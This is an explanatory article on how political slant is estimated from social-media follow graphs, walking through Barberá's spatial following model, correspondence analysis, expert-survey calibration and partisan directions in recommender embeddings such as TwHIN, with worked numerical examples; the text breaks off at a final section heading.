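# Political slant in embeddings learned from social-media follow graphs, and how to measure it

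## What is a follow-graph embedding, and what does it mean for one to be politically slanted?

A follow-graph embedding represents each account on a social-media platform as a list of numbers, which a computer program calculates from who follows whom. Accounts with the same followers get similar lists. On X (formerly Twitter), researchers have repeatedly found that these lists order politicians, news outlets and ordinary users from left to right, although the program is given no political labels. Whether this makes an embedding "biased" depends on the meaning of the word, which people use for several things that need not occur together.

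### From a table of follows to a score

A follow graph is a network with a link from each user to every account they follow. It can be written as a table with one row per user and one column per account, with a 1 where the user follows the account and a 0 where they don't. Here is a small invented example.

| | Left-wing legislator | Right-wing legislator | Newspaper | Football club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
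| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program receives only the 1s and 0s, without the column headings. Real tables are far larger. The American table in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (Barberá, 2015), an influential study of political following on Twitter, covers 301,537 users and 318 political accounts. A 0 is weaker evidence than a 1, since the user may dislike the account or never have come across it.

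An embedding gives every user and every account a short list of numbers, or vector. El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, describe the embeddings that Twitter trained for its own recommendations, one of them centred on the follow graph, at a scale of more than a billion users, tweets and other items and a hundred billion links. Training starts from arbitrary vectors. The program takes a real link, say from Ana to the newspaper, and makes fake ones by swapping one end for a randomly chosen item of the same kind. It then adjusts the vectors so that real links score high and fake ones score low, and repeats this over the whole network. The score of a link is

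f = (θ_s + θ_r) · θ_t

where θ_s is the vector of the follower, θ_t the vector of the followed account, and θ_r a vector shared by all links of one type, here "follows". The only thing the program has to get right is whether a link exists.

The dot in that formula is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose, leaving θ_r out, that training on the small table has given each account two numbers. The left-wing legislator has (−1, 0), the right-wing one (1, 0), the newspaper (−0.9, 0) and the football club (0, 1). Ana has (−1, −1), Ben (−1, 1), Chloe (1, 1) and Dev (1, −1). Ana's score with the newspaper is (−1)(−0.9) + (−1)(0) = 0.9, and her score with the right-wing legislator is −1. All sixteen scores are positive where the table has a 1 and negative where it has a 0. The first number has become a left-right position and the second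 a taste for football, because those two differences explain who follows whom.

In real embeddings, politics usually corresponds to a direction that combines all the numbers in an account's vector, not to a single number. Such a direction is a partisan axis, and an account's position along it is the account's placement. X's embedding, for example, has 256 numbers per account, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so there is no reason for one of those numbers to represent politics by itself. Political scientists often start instead from correspondence analysis, which compresses the table of follows directly into a few dimensions.

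A recommender ranks accounts by these scores. If a second newspaper joins the platform and gets the vector (0.8, 0.1), it scores 0.9 with Chloe and −0.9 with Ana, so the recommender suggests it to Chloe. Recommenders choose posts in much the same way. In the code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed, one component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another represents the user's features and history of likes, replies and shares as one vector and each post as another, and retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest inner products with the user's. A larger model then predicts how likely the user is to like, share or block each candidate, and the system orders the feed by a weighted sum of those predictions. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models* describes LinkedIn's system, which uses embeddings to cut several million candidate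 posts to 2,000 in a few milliseconds.

LinkedIn computes its vectors from text, and X's feed relies heavily on engagement, so these feeds use something related to follow-graph embeddings but seldom the embeddings themselves. X's "Who to follow" list probably comes closest to using one. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) cites an estimate that this list drives over an eighth of all follow links on the platform.

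### Why follows carry political information

If the program is given no political information, the ordering has to come from whom users follow. The usual explanation is homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews decades of evidence for it in marriage, friendship, work and many other relationships. The paper distinguishes baseline homophily, the amount expected by chance given the people available, from inbreeding homophily, the amount beyond that baseline. If 70% of the political accounts on a platform are left-wing, a user who follows them at random will have a list that is about 70% left-wing. Left-wing users whose lists are 90% left-wing exceed that baseline by 20 points.

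Even the excess does not prove that people choose whom to follow based on politics. Members of one party also tend to share a region, an age group or a religion, and inbreeding homophily, as McPherson and colleagues define it, includes ties that arise from these shared traits. The platform may also have suggested the like-minded accounts.

Barberá argues that following a politician is a real political choice, because the account's posts take up attention that could have gone to others and because reading views one rejects is unpleasant. People should therefore tend to follow politicians whose positions are near their own. *A political cartography of news sharing* (Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme, 2025) treats each follow as a noisy signal of political closeness, comparable to one answer in a long survey. A journalist who follows every party leader adds noise, but the pattern still holds across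 hundreds of thousands of users.

There is also experimental evidence that people prefer to follow accounts of their own party. For *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) created eight accounts that looked alike except for the American party they supported and how strongly. They randomly assigned 842 Twitter users to receive a follow from one of them. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account of their own party as one of the other party, a gap of about 9 percentage points, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Since the accounts belonged to strangers and the assignment was random, neither old friendships nor the platform's suggestions can explain the gap. However, the participants had all retweeted one of two partisan news channels, and returning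 a stranger's follow is a smaller decision than seeking out a politician, so it is hard to estimate from this experiment how much of the whole follow graph party explains.

If left-wing and right-wing users follow different accounts for any reason, their vectors will differ. The reason matters a great deal, however, when deciding whether to call the resulting axis "ideology". Homophily also occurs along traits other than politics, so an embedding of the entire network might produce a main dimension that has nothing to do with ideology. This is why Barberá used a selected list of politicians, think tanks and news outlets.

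### The left-right scale and the ideal point

The left-right scale puts political positions on a single line, which Americans usually describe as running from liberal to conservative. An ideal point is a person's estimated position on such a line. By convention, the left gets negative numbers, so a more negative ideal point means a more liberal person (*Ideology Detection for Twitter Users with Heterogeneous Types of Links*, 2016). The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and scores estimated separately for two countries are not directly comparable.

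The idea comes from the study of legislators' votes. Poole and Rosenthal (1985), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, assumed that each legislator has a fixed position and tends to vote for whichever outcome is closer to it. If passing a bill would put policy at 0.4 and rejecting it would leave policy at −0.2, legislators to the right of the midpoint, 0.1, will mostly vote yes and the rest mostly no. One vote splits a chamber into two groups, and several hundred votes with different dividing points order its members quite finely. Their program, NOMINATE, used this model to estimate US senators' positions from their recorded votes. Poole and Daniels (1985), in *Ideology, Party, and Voting in the U.S. Congress, 1959–1980*, applied a related method to 190,000 ratings of members of Congress by interest groups and found a single liberal-conservative dimension behind them. Clinton,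 Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, later gave the approach a Bayesian form that works for legislatures of any size and any number of votes. Some economists instead interpret legislators' votes as attempts to please constituents issue by issue in order to win re-election. An ideal point, the position estimated for a legislator, summarises how they vote, and on that reading it need not reflect what they privately believe.

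Barberá carried the model over to Twitter by replacing votes with follows: the chance that a user at θ follows an account at φ falls with the squared distance between them. This looks unlike an inner product, but

(θ − φ)² = θ² + φ² − 2θφ

and the first two terms depend on the user alone and on the account alone. Barberá's model already has one adjustable term for how many political accounts a user follows and another for how popular an account is, and these can absorb them. What remains is θφ times a constant, which is the inner product of two vectors with one entry each. Estimating ideal points from follows and training a one-dimensional embedding are thus close to the same exercise.

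One dimension suits the United States, where people's economic and social views tend to go together, but it may be too few for other countries. Gaisbauer and colleagues argue that Germany, like most European countries, needs two, partly because supporters of right-wing populist parties differ from traditional conservatives in ways that one dimension doesn't capture.

### What people mean by "bias"

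The weakest claim is that an embedding has encoded slant, meaning that someone can read political information out of its vectors. For example, a student might train an embedding on the follow graph of a birdwatching platform that shows posts in chronological order. If the vectors let her correctly guess how eight in ten users vote, the embedding has encoded slant, even though it doesn't affect what users see. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's best-known number, a correlation of 0.887 between a direction in their reconstruction of X's embedding and users' left-right positions, measures encoded slant.

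A system has outcome bias if it shows or amplifies one political side more than a stated baseline would. Suppose two parties each supply half of the political posts in a platform's time-ordered feeds, and the right-wing party's share rises to 60% when the platform switches to a ranked feed. Relative to the time-ordered feed, the ranked feed has outcome bias towards the right. If the baseline is instead each party's share of likes, and the right-wing party also earns 60% of those, the ranked feed has no outcome bias. An accusation of outcome bias is therefore hard to assess without a stated baseline.

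A ranked feed can favour one party even if the embedding has no political direction. For example, it might favour the right only because it favours video and the right-wing party posts more of it. Conversely, a recommender could rely heavily on a left-right direction without giving either party more reach, if it sends left-wing posts to left-wing users and right-wing posts to right-wing users in equal measure. One could still object that this system keeps the two audiences apart, which is a different problem from favouritism.

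The word is also used in a third way, to describe the outlets themselves. An outlet's audience slant is the political leaning of its followers, and its content slant is the leaning of what it publishes. Suppose a regional newspaper covers harvests, roadworks and the local court. Readers who do not know its name judge its articles neutral, but its followers live in the countryside and mostly vote conservative. It has a right-leaning audience slant and no content slant. A follow-graph embedding will place it on the right, because the embedding is learned only from who follows whom. Similarly, the newspaper in the table above is at −0.9 because Ana and Ben follow it, regardless of what it prints.

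In practice, the two kinds of slant differ on individual stories. *Random Walks with Erasure* (Paudel and Bernstein, 2021) examined links that people shared around Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The Daily Telegraph, a conservative newspaper, had backed Leave, but its report that the Leave campaigner Nigel Farage had called a campaign pledge on health funding a mistake was popular with Remain supporters. Leave supporters shared other Telegraph articles. Giving the Telegraph a single position averages over these differences between stories.

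### Who measures it, and why

Political scientists were the first to estimate political positions from follows, because they wanted positions for people who never vote in a legislature. Surveys can supply these but cost a lot, and records of campaign donations cover only people who donate. Follow data covers millions of citizens and places them on the same scale as the politicians they follow. However, the sample is unrepresentative. Barberá notes that American Twitter users are younger and better off than the average citizen, and the study kept only those who followed at least three political accounts.

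Outside researchers who audit platforms can see what a recommender shows but have no access to its vectors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had to infer X's vectors from 2.5 million recommendations that 682 volunteers in France shared through a browser plug-in. Auditors can use a partisan axis to investigate whether political leaning plays a part in what a platform suggests.

Encoded slant can matter to privacy regulators even if it benefits no political side. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data that reveals political opinions unless the person has explicitly consented, and Brazil, South Korea and Switzerland have comparable rules. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that such rules may cover a recommender that infers users' political leanings as an unintended by-product. Regulators would then have to decide how accurate an inferred leaning must be before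 it counts as a political opinion.

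## How do follows alone place politicians and news outlets on a left-right scale?

The simplest way to place news outlets using follows is to count the followers they share. If many people who follow one newspaper also follow another, the two probably appeal to similar readers and should be placed near each other. Political scientists now use more careful methods that adjust for some accounts having hundreds of times more followers than others, but these methods still work from the table of who follows whom. Researchers use their knowledge of politics when they choose which accounts to include and decide which end of the scale is the left.

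### An early map from shared followers

An, Cha and colleagues (2012), in *Visualizing Media Bias through Twitter*, mapped 24 American news accounts with 7.8 million followers in all. They defined the closeness of two outlets as the number of users who follow both, divided by the number who follow at least one. Two outlets with 100 followers each, 50 of them shared, have a closeness of 50/150, or 0.33. They then converted closeness into distance, so that each outlet lies nearest to the outlets whose audiences overlap most with its own.

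Distances alone don't show which accounts are on the left or right. An and colleagues placed accounts on a line using a technique for assigning coordinates to computers on the Internet. They fixed the positions of a few landmarks, then put everything else where its distances to the landmarks fit best. The landmarks were Fox News at 39.7, Good Morning America at 56.1, the Today show at 64 and NPR News at 66.3, on a scale from 0 (strongly conservative) to 100 (strongly liberal). Earlier research had computed those scores from the think tanks each outlet cited, so the landmarks' positions reflect the slant of their content, while audiences determine all other positions.

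The map looked broadly plausible, with NPR News and the New York Times towards one end and Fox News and the Washington Times towards the other. But the Washington Post was close to the Washington Times, its conservative rival, possibly because people in the same city follow both. With only Fox News and the Today show as landmarks, the positions of eight other outlets had a correlation of 0.51 with their think-tank scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With so few outlets, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

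The closeness measure also depends on follower counts, so two outlets with the same politics can look far apart if one has many more followers. The New York Times had 1,755,740 followers and U.S. News had 4,747. Even if every follower of U.S. News also followed the Times, their closeness would be only 4,747/1,755,740, or about 0.003.

### The spatial following model

Barberá deals with fame explicitly. The probability that user i follows account j is

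P(i follows j) = logistic(α_j + β_i − γ(θ_i − φ_j)²)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −5 becomes 0.007. The last term lowers the probability of a follow as the squared distance between the user's position θ_i and the account's position φ_j grows. γ sets the strength of this effect, and if it were zero, political distance would have no effect on following. α_j is the account's popularity, and β_i is the user's activity, which covers both their interest in politics and how readily they follow people in general.

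Suppose a left-wing user at −1 has an activity of −2, γ is 1, and two politicians, at −1 and +1, each have a popularity of 1. The user follows the first with probability logistic(−1), or 0.27, and the second with probability logistic(−5), or 0.007. If both politicians' popularity rises to 3, the probabilities rise to 0.73 and 0.05, so the user is still much more likely to follow the politician on their own side.

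Without the popularity term, distance would have to explain differences in follower counts. Barack Obama had far more followers than a typical member of Congress, so the model would have to place him close to as many users as possible, somewhere in the middle, and place an obscure senator far from everybody. The activity term prevents the same mistake with users, since someone who follows a hundred politicians would otherwise look like a centrist. With both terms in the formula, positions depend mostly on which accounts a user follows and much less on how many.

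None of these quantities can be observed directly, so a program has to infer them from the 1s and 0s. For any guess at the positions, popularities and activities, the formula gives a probability for every cell of the table. Multiplying those probabilities gives how likely the real table would be if the guess were right. The program tries a long sequence of guesses, spending more time on the ones that make the real table likely, and the spread of the values it visits gives a margin of error for each position. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that follow decisions are independent once position, popularity and activity are known, which is a simplification because people often follow several accounts at once from a list that someone else, or the platform, has put together.

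Barberá's American table has about 96 million cells, too many for this procedure to handle at once, so the work has two stages. The first stage estimates the political accounts' positions and popularity from a random sample of 10,000 users who each follow at least ten of those accounts. The second holds these estimates fixed and places every user separately, so many processors can work at the same time. For the sampled users, who go through both stages, the two sets of position estimates have a correlation of 0.999.

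News outlets go through exactly the same calculation as politicians, so their positions are estimates of audience slant.

### Correspondence analysis, step by step

Even in two stages, the procedure is slow for millions of users, so most later researchers use correspondence analysis, which replaces the long sequence of guesses with a single matrix calculation. In *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks*, Peralta, Ramaciotti and colleagues (2023) extend Barberá's formula from one dimension to several and use correspondence analysis to approximate it.

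A small table of six users illustrates the calculation. Each user follows two of four accounts: a Democrat (D), a Republican (R) and two news outlets (N1 and N2).

| | D | R | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| User 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| User 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| User 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first step turns the table into proportions. There are 12 follows, so each 1 becomes 1/12, or 0.083, and the whole table adds up to 1.

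The row and column totals are called masses. Every user has a mass of 2/12, or 1/6, and every account has a mass of 3/12, or 1/4. If users had no preference for any kind of account, the expected value in each cell would be the product of its row and column masses, 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24, or about 0.042.

The third step compares what happened with what this baseline predicts. For each cell, the standardised residual is

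(observed proportion − expected proportion) / √(expected proportion)

which is +0.204 for every follow in the table and −0.204 for every missing one. In matrix notation, S = D_r^(−1/2) (P − rcᵀ) D_c^(−1/2), where P holds the proportions, r and c are the lists of row and column masses, and D_r and D_c are the same masses written as diagonal matrices. This step does roughly the job of Barberá's popularity and activity terms. An account with ten times as many followers has an expected value ten times as high, so a follow of it is less surprising and counts for less.

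The squared residuals add up to the table's total inertia, which measures how far the follows depart from the baseline. This table has 24 cells with a squared residual of 1/24 each, so its inertia is 1.

The fourth step is a singular value decomposition, which breaks the table of residuals into a sum of simple patterns, or axes, with the strongest first. Each pattern has one number per user, one number per account and a singular value, which measures the pattern's strength. A pattern's contribution to a cell is the product of the user's number, the account's number and the singular value. Two patterns are enough to reproduce this table exactly. The stronger has a singular value of 0.816, and its square, 2/3, is the pattern's share of the inertia. The other has a singular value of 0.577 and accounts for the remaining 1/3.

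Finally, the program converts each pattern into coordinates by dividing every number by the square root of the user's or account's mass and multiplying by the singular value. On the first axis, this gives:

| Position | Accounts | Users |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | | 1 and 2 |
| +0.816 | D and N1 | |
| 0 | | 5 and 6 |
| −0.816 | R and N2 | |
| −1 | | 3 and 4 |

Each account sits at the average position of its followers, stretched outwards by a factor of 1/0.816. D's followers are at 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.667, and 0.667/0.816 is 0.816. Each user likewise sits at the average position of the accounts they follow, stretched by the same factor. User 5 follows D and N2, whose positions average 0, so user 5 is at 0.

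The calculation uses no party labels, so the same pattern of follows for two football clubs and two fan magazines would give identical numbers. N1 is placed beside the Democrat because two of its three followers also follow the Democrat, and N2 is placed beside the Republican for the same reason. The second axis separates users 5 and 6, whose follows the first axis can't explain.

The averaging rule can also place accounts added later without changing the axis, a step researchers call projection. Suppose a third outlet joins, and users 3 and 5 follow it. Their average position is −0.5, so the outlet goes at −0.5/0.816, or −0.61.

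Real tables are much messier than this one. *Estimating Ideal Points of British MPs Through Their Social Media Followership* (2023) covers 591 members of the British parliament, and its first axis accounts for only 3.6% of the inertia. *Your most telling friends* (Ramaciotti Morales, Cointet and Laborde, 2021) reports about 1% for each of the first two axes in a French table with 831 members of parliament. A table with 591 columns can have up to 590 axes, and if they were all equally strong, each would account for 0.17%. The British left-right axis is therefore about twenty times as strong as an average one. Most of the reasons a person follows a particular politician have nothing to do with left and right, and the axis emerges only because a small left-right tendency is consistent across hundreds of thousands of people.

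Correspondence analysis does not always remove the effect of popularity completely. Gaisbauer and colleagues analysed 433 German members of parliament and found that the second axis largely tracked their follower counts, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This axis placed prominent figures from different parties close together. The researchers discarded it and kept the first and third.

### What the model leaves open

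Barberá's formula uses positions only through the distances between them, so several different sets of positions fit the same table equally well. Adding 5 to every position changes no distance, and neither does reversing every sign, which swaps left and right. With two or more dimensions, rotating the whole map also preserves the distances. Doubling every position changes the distances, but dividing γ by four at the same time keeps every penalty the same.

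Barberá sets the scale's origin and unit by fixing the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. To set its direction, the program starts its search with left-wing politicians at −1 and right-wing politicians at +1, which is normally enough to prevent a mirror-image result. Party labels serve here only to determine which end is left and which is right.

Correspondence analysis ranks its axes by inertia, which removes most of the freedom to rotate them, but the sign of each axis is still arbitrary. In the worked example the Democrat came out positive, so a researcher who wants the usual convention, with the left negative, would flip every sign. The unit also varies, because some researchers skip the multiplication by the singular value in the last step, which would put D at 1 instead of 0.816. The ranking reflects only how much variation each axis explains, so it depends heavily on which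 accounts and users researchers include in the table.

### Choosing the accounts and the users

The accounts included in the table, called anchor accounts, determine what the axis means. Barberá's list includes only accounts with more than 5,000 followers in the United States or 2,000 in the European countries. The list must include well-known figures from the extremes as well as ordinary partisans, because otherwise nothing marks the ends of the scale.

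Including one unsuitable group can distort the scale. When the British study included members of the Scottish National Party and other nationalist parties in the calculation, the nationalists' positions shifted a lot, as did those of members of other parties who represent places outside England. Many people follow politicians from their own nation, and this regional pattern overwhelmed the left-right one. The solution was to calculate the axis without the nationalists and project them onto it afterwards.

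Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, use projection to place more people on the scale. They calculated an American left-right axis from 6,107 users who each followed at least ten of 882 political accounts. They then added 788 other accounts, including the television channel MSNBC, that were especially popular with the most liberal or most conservative fifth of those users. This let them place anyone who followed at least one account on the longer list, though a position based on a single follow is weak evidence.

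Most studies require users to follow more than one of the chosen accounts. Barberá, Gaisbauer and colleagues, Peralta and colleagues, and Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues all drop users who follow fewer than three. A user who follows only one politician provides no information about which politicians belong together. If most of a politician's followers follow no other politician, that politician also looks almost disconnected from the rest of the table, and the program can waste an axis separating that politician from the others.

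The British study tested the rule by repeating the analysis with different minimums. It compared each result with the placements of 70 academic experts, who had ordered 30 of the politicians from left to right. The table shows the correlation with the experts' placements for all the politicians together and within each of the two main parties.

| Minimum number of MPs a user must follow | Users left | All MPs | Conservatives | Labour |
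|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,460,657 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2,161,097 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1,450,688 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 424,297 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 12,079 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 350 | 694 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Requiring users to follow at least three politicians works best, but only slightly better than requiring two or four. The experts placed only 13 politicians from each main party, so these small differences probably mean little. More extreme minimums make a larger difference. With no minimum, the method can tell the parties apart but cannot order Conservatives at all. With a very high minimum, the only users left follow a large part of the parliament, and their follows no longer depend on politics.

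Almost 33 million users followed at least one of Barberá's American accounts. Less than 1% remained after the three-account rule and further filters that removed inactive users, foreign users and people who rarely mentioned the 2012 presidential candidates. Losing so many users does little harm for placing politicians, since politically interested followers are good judges of them. It matters much more when someone uses the positions to describe the public.

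Studies differ on how to treat users who follow exactly the same accounts. Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues keep one user from each such group, for technical reasons. Gaisbauer and colleagues keep them all because removing duplicates can change the map. In the worked example, the left-right order existed only because more people chose the consistent combinations. Removing the duplicates leaves only users 1, 3, 5 and 6, and the two axes then hold exactly half of the inertia each, so nothing favours the axis that groups D with N1 over the one that groups D with N2.

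### Calibration to expert surveys

A position of 0.8 on a scale with an arbitrary unit is hard to interpret. European researchers often solve this with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on numerical scales. In the 2019 edition, 421 experts rated parties' general left-right position from 0 to 10 and also rated them on several dozen narrower issues.

The calibration uses parties as reference points, because they have a position in both places. A party's position on the follow map is the average of its members of parliament. Suppose a left-wing party averages −1 on the map and 3 in the survey, and a right-wing party averages +1 and 8. The line through these two points is

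survey score = 5.5 + 2.5 × map position

so a user at 0.4 gets a survey score of 6.5. If the map had come out mirrored, the slope would be negative and the formula would correct it automatically. Calibration therefore settles origin, unit and direction all at once. It also gives maps from different countries a shared scale, which *Embedding social graphs from multiple national settings in common empirical opinion spaces* exploits. Individuals can end up below 0 or above 10, because a party's position is an average and some of its politicians and followers are more extreme than that.

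When the map has several dimensions, the survey also helps find the left-right direction. Gaisbauer and colleagues rotated their German map in one-degree steps to find the angle at which party positions agreed best with the survey, comparing one axis with the left-right scale and the other with a separate issue. At that angle, the left-right correlation was 0.94. It is high partly because they chose the angle for best agreement, and it is based on only seven points.

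Peralta and colleagues compute a left-right score as a weighted sum of the first seven axes plus a constant. The method comes from *Inferring Attitudinal Spaces in Social Networks* (2022) and is available as a software package, *Language-Independent Network Attitudinal Embedding*. It has eight adjustable numbers, which are fitted to the survey positions of eight French parties. Eight numbers can fit eight points exactly, so the parties would land on their survey positions even if the follow graph contained hardly any political information, and agreement with the survey is therefore not evidence that the score measures slant. The researchers knew this, so they also checked whether users who described themselves as left-wing or right-wing in their profiles fell on the expected side, and they mostly did.

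The claim that follows alone produce a left-right order is strongest for methods with a single axis, because calibrating that axis against expert ratings changes the scores but not their order, except possibly to reverse it. When a method combines seven axes, the expert ratings help determine the order, and the method starts to resemble a program trained to predict party positions.

### Limits of follows, and adding text

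Correspondence analysis places an account by its followers, so it can't distinguish between different reasons for having a mixed audience. In the worked example, an account that all six users followed would land at 0, whether it was a neutral news agency or a partisan whom half the users followed to keep an eye on the other side. Famous politicians are the most likely to be misplaced this way. Between the 2015 and 2022 data, the estimated positions of Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton all moved about halfway towards zero. It's unlikely that all three became that much less liberal, and more likely that their audiences had become more mixed.

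Old reference data can also misplace users. A popular set of ready-made positions for American accounts dates from 2015, but researchers were still using it to place users years later. When one group replaced it with 2022 data on 933 accounts and their followers, some self-described Democrats moved from the conservative side to the liberal side.

*From graphons to real-world networks* (2026) uses Barberá's positions as the starting opinions in a simulation of Twitter debates about gun control and Obamacare. According to the paper, these positions measure general ideology, which may differ from a person's view on guns. The simulation's opinions and network both come from who is connected to whom, so a match between them is less impressive than it would be if the opinions came from a survey.

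The researchers who compiled the 2022 accounts tried to reduce the problem of mixed audiences by also using what people write. Their joint model gives each user one position. The chance of following an account depends on that position multiplied by a number for the account, and the chance of using a word depends on the same position multiplied by a number for the word. A user on the right would be more likely both to follow Republican politicians and to use words typical of Republicans.

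A program measures how similar each pair of users is in the accounts they follow and, separately, in the words they use. It adjusts both measures so that very active users and very common words do not dominate, then adds them with equal weight. The strongest pattern in the combined table mostly reflects overall activity, and the second strongest gives the left-right positions. Without the words, the method is equivalent to correspondence analysis.

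For the 933 political accounts, the joint model separated Democrats from Republicans more clearly than follows or words alone, and put independents near the centre. Hillary Clinton, the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson and CNN, which had all looked moderate for their side, moved further from the centre. In simulations, adding sources of data also improved the ordering of the most extreme people. But the simulations assumed that every source reflected the same underlying position, so they can't show whether follows and words do.

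A model that separates the parties more clearly isn't necessarily more accurate, because party labels can confirm that Clinton belongs on the left but not how far left. Follows and words may also measure different things. The regional newspaper with conservative readers and neutral articles would be on the right based on its followers and near the centre based on its words, and the joint model would put it somewhere in between. That position may be a reasonable summary of the newspaper, but it no longer measures audience slant.

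## How is a partisan direction found in a recommender's embedding?

Correspondence analysis starts with political accounts a researcher has picked, so politics is likely to be the strongest pattern in the table. A platform trains its recommender on everything its users do, including following footballers and clicking on advertisements. Any partisan axis in the embedding is one direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and researchers have to search for it. The usual methods take a few lines of code and nearly always return a direction, but showing that it measures politics is much harder.

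### How Twitter trained TwHIN

El-Kishky and colleagues trained TwHIN on a network in which users follow other users and write, like, reply to or repost tweets. Each type of link has its own vector in the scoring formula given earlier, so a "follows" link from user s to account t has the score (θ_s + θ_follows) · θ_t.

Twitter trained two versions of the embedding, one centred on follows and the other on engagement with tweets, to keep these two dense kinds of link from interfering with each other. Nearly every user both follows accounts and engages with tweets. Both versions also include sparser links, such as clicks on advertisements, so even the follow version is not based on follows alone.

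Training looks for the vectors that maximise

Σ [ log σ(f(real link)) + Σ log σ(−f(fake link)) ]

where σ is the logistic function. The outer sum covers all real links, and the inner sum covers the fake links made from each one. Suppose a real link scores 2, and the program makes two fakes by swapping in other accounts, which score −3 and 1. The three terms are log 0.88 = −0.13, log 0.95 = −0.05 and log 0.27 = −1.31. The fake link at 1 is the worst mistake, so it gets the largest correction. The program moves the account in the real link towards θ_s + θ_follows by an amount proportional to 0.12, the gap between 0.88 and a perfect 1. It moves the fake accounts away by amounts proportional to 0.05 and 0.73.

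Two accounts with the same followers receive nearly the same pushes, which is why their vectors end up close together.

The score of a "follows" link can also be written as θ_s · θ_t + θ_follows · θ_t. The second term is the same for every user, so it works much like the popularity term in Barberá's model. A widely followed account can score highly just because its embedding points in the same direction as θ_follows.

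Twitter used the vectors in several products. For "Who to follow", it retrieved the accounts whose vectors best matched the user's. Using one vector per user worked poorly, finding only 0.58% of the relevant accounts in the first ten suggestions. Describing each user by several clusters of interests raised this to 3.70%. Adding the vectors to an advertising model cut the cost of each conversion, such as an app installation, by 10.3%, and adding them to search improved results slightly. Any political information in the vectors could therefore have influenced advertising and search as well as follow suggestions.

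TwHIN is now mainly a historical example. X listed it among the shared models in the recommendation code it published in 2023. xAI's *Phoenix*, part of the code released in January 2026, uses transformers (the type of neural network behind chatbots) to retrieve and rank posts. Retrieval still relies on inner products, so the search for a partisan direction works in much the same way.

### Inner products and distances

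Barberá's model and TwHIN can rank accounts differently for moderate users. Suppose a user is at 0.5 and two accounts with the same popularity term are at 0.5 and 2. With γ set to 1, Barberá's distance penalties are 0 and 2.25, so the user is more likely to follow the account at 0.5. The inner products are 0.25 and 1, so a one-dimensional embedding that scores accounts by inner product would recommend the more extreme account.

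Barberá's model can make this correction with each account's separate popularity number. TwHIN has no such number, so the correction has to go into the vectors, for example as a second entry. If the account's vector is (φ, −φ²) and the user's is (2θ, 1), their inner product is 2θφ − φ², which equals the distance penalty apart from a term that depends only on the user. The two accounts then score 0.25 and −2, a gap of 2.25 in favour of the nearby one. But the accounts now lie on a curve, and an extra dimension separates moderates from extremists. A single straight axis can still put the accounts in left-right order, though it misses part of the political information.

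Inner products also grow with the length of the vectors. An account far out on the axis may have an unusually partisan audience or just a long vector. Many researchers therefore scale every vector to the same length before measuring its position.

### Subtracting one party's average from the other's

The simplest method uses anchor accounts from both parties. If μ_D is the average of the Democrats' vectors and μ_R the average of the Republicans', the direction and an account's score are

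w = (μ_R − μ_D) / ‖μ_R − μ_D‖

score(x) = w · (x − m), where m = (μ_D + μ_R) / 2

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with Democrats at (−2, 1) and (0, 3) and Republicans at (1, 7) and (3, 5). The party averages are (−1, 2) and (2, 6). Subtracting the Democratic average from the Republican average gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction w is (0.6, 0.8). The midpoint m of the two averages is (0.5, 4).

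A news outlet at (3, 5) is (2.5, 1) away from the midpoint and scores 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 = +2.3. Another at (−1, 3) scores −1.7. The party averages are −2.5 and +2.5, so dividing all scores by 2.5 puts the parties at −1 and +1 and the outlets at +0.92 and −0.68. The first outlet's audience is almost as far to the right as that of a typical Republican politician in the sample.

In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2020), Waller and Anderson applied a version of this method to Reddit, a network of discussion forums. They represented each of 10,006 forums as 150 numbers, using only data on who commented where. They started with the difference between r/democrats and r/Conservative. A program then added the nine pairs of neighbouring forums whose differences pointed most nearly the same way, such as r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters,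 and averaged all ten differences to get the partisan direction. The idea came from research on word embeddings, which had found directions for gender and social class.

Waller and Anderson recommend starting from two forums that are as similar as possible except in their politics. Subtracting one forum's vector from the other's then cancels whatever the two have in common. If one forum were for news and the other for jokes, the resulting direction would partly measure humour.

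A score near zero can mean that a forum is moderate or that it has nothing to do with politics. Waller and Anderson also added the vectors of each pair to get a second direction that measures how political a forum is. A forum for lesbian gamers was 2.2 standard deviations to the left of the average forum on the partisan axis, but 1.2 below average on the political one. Its members resemble those of left-wing forums, but the forum is not mainly about politics.

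### Fitting a direction to known scores

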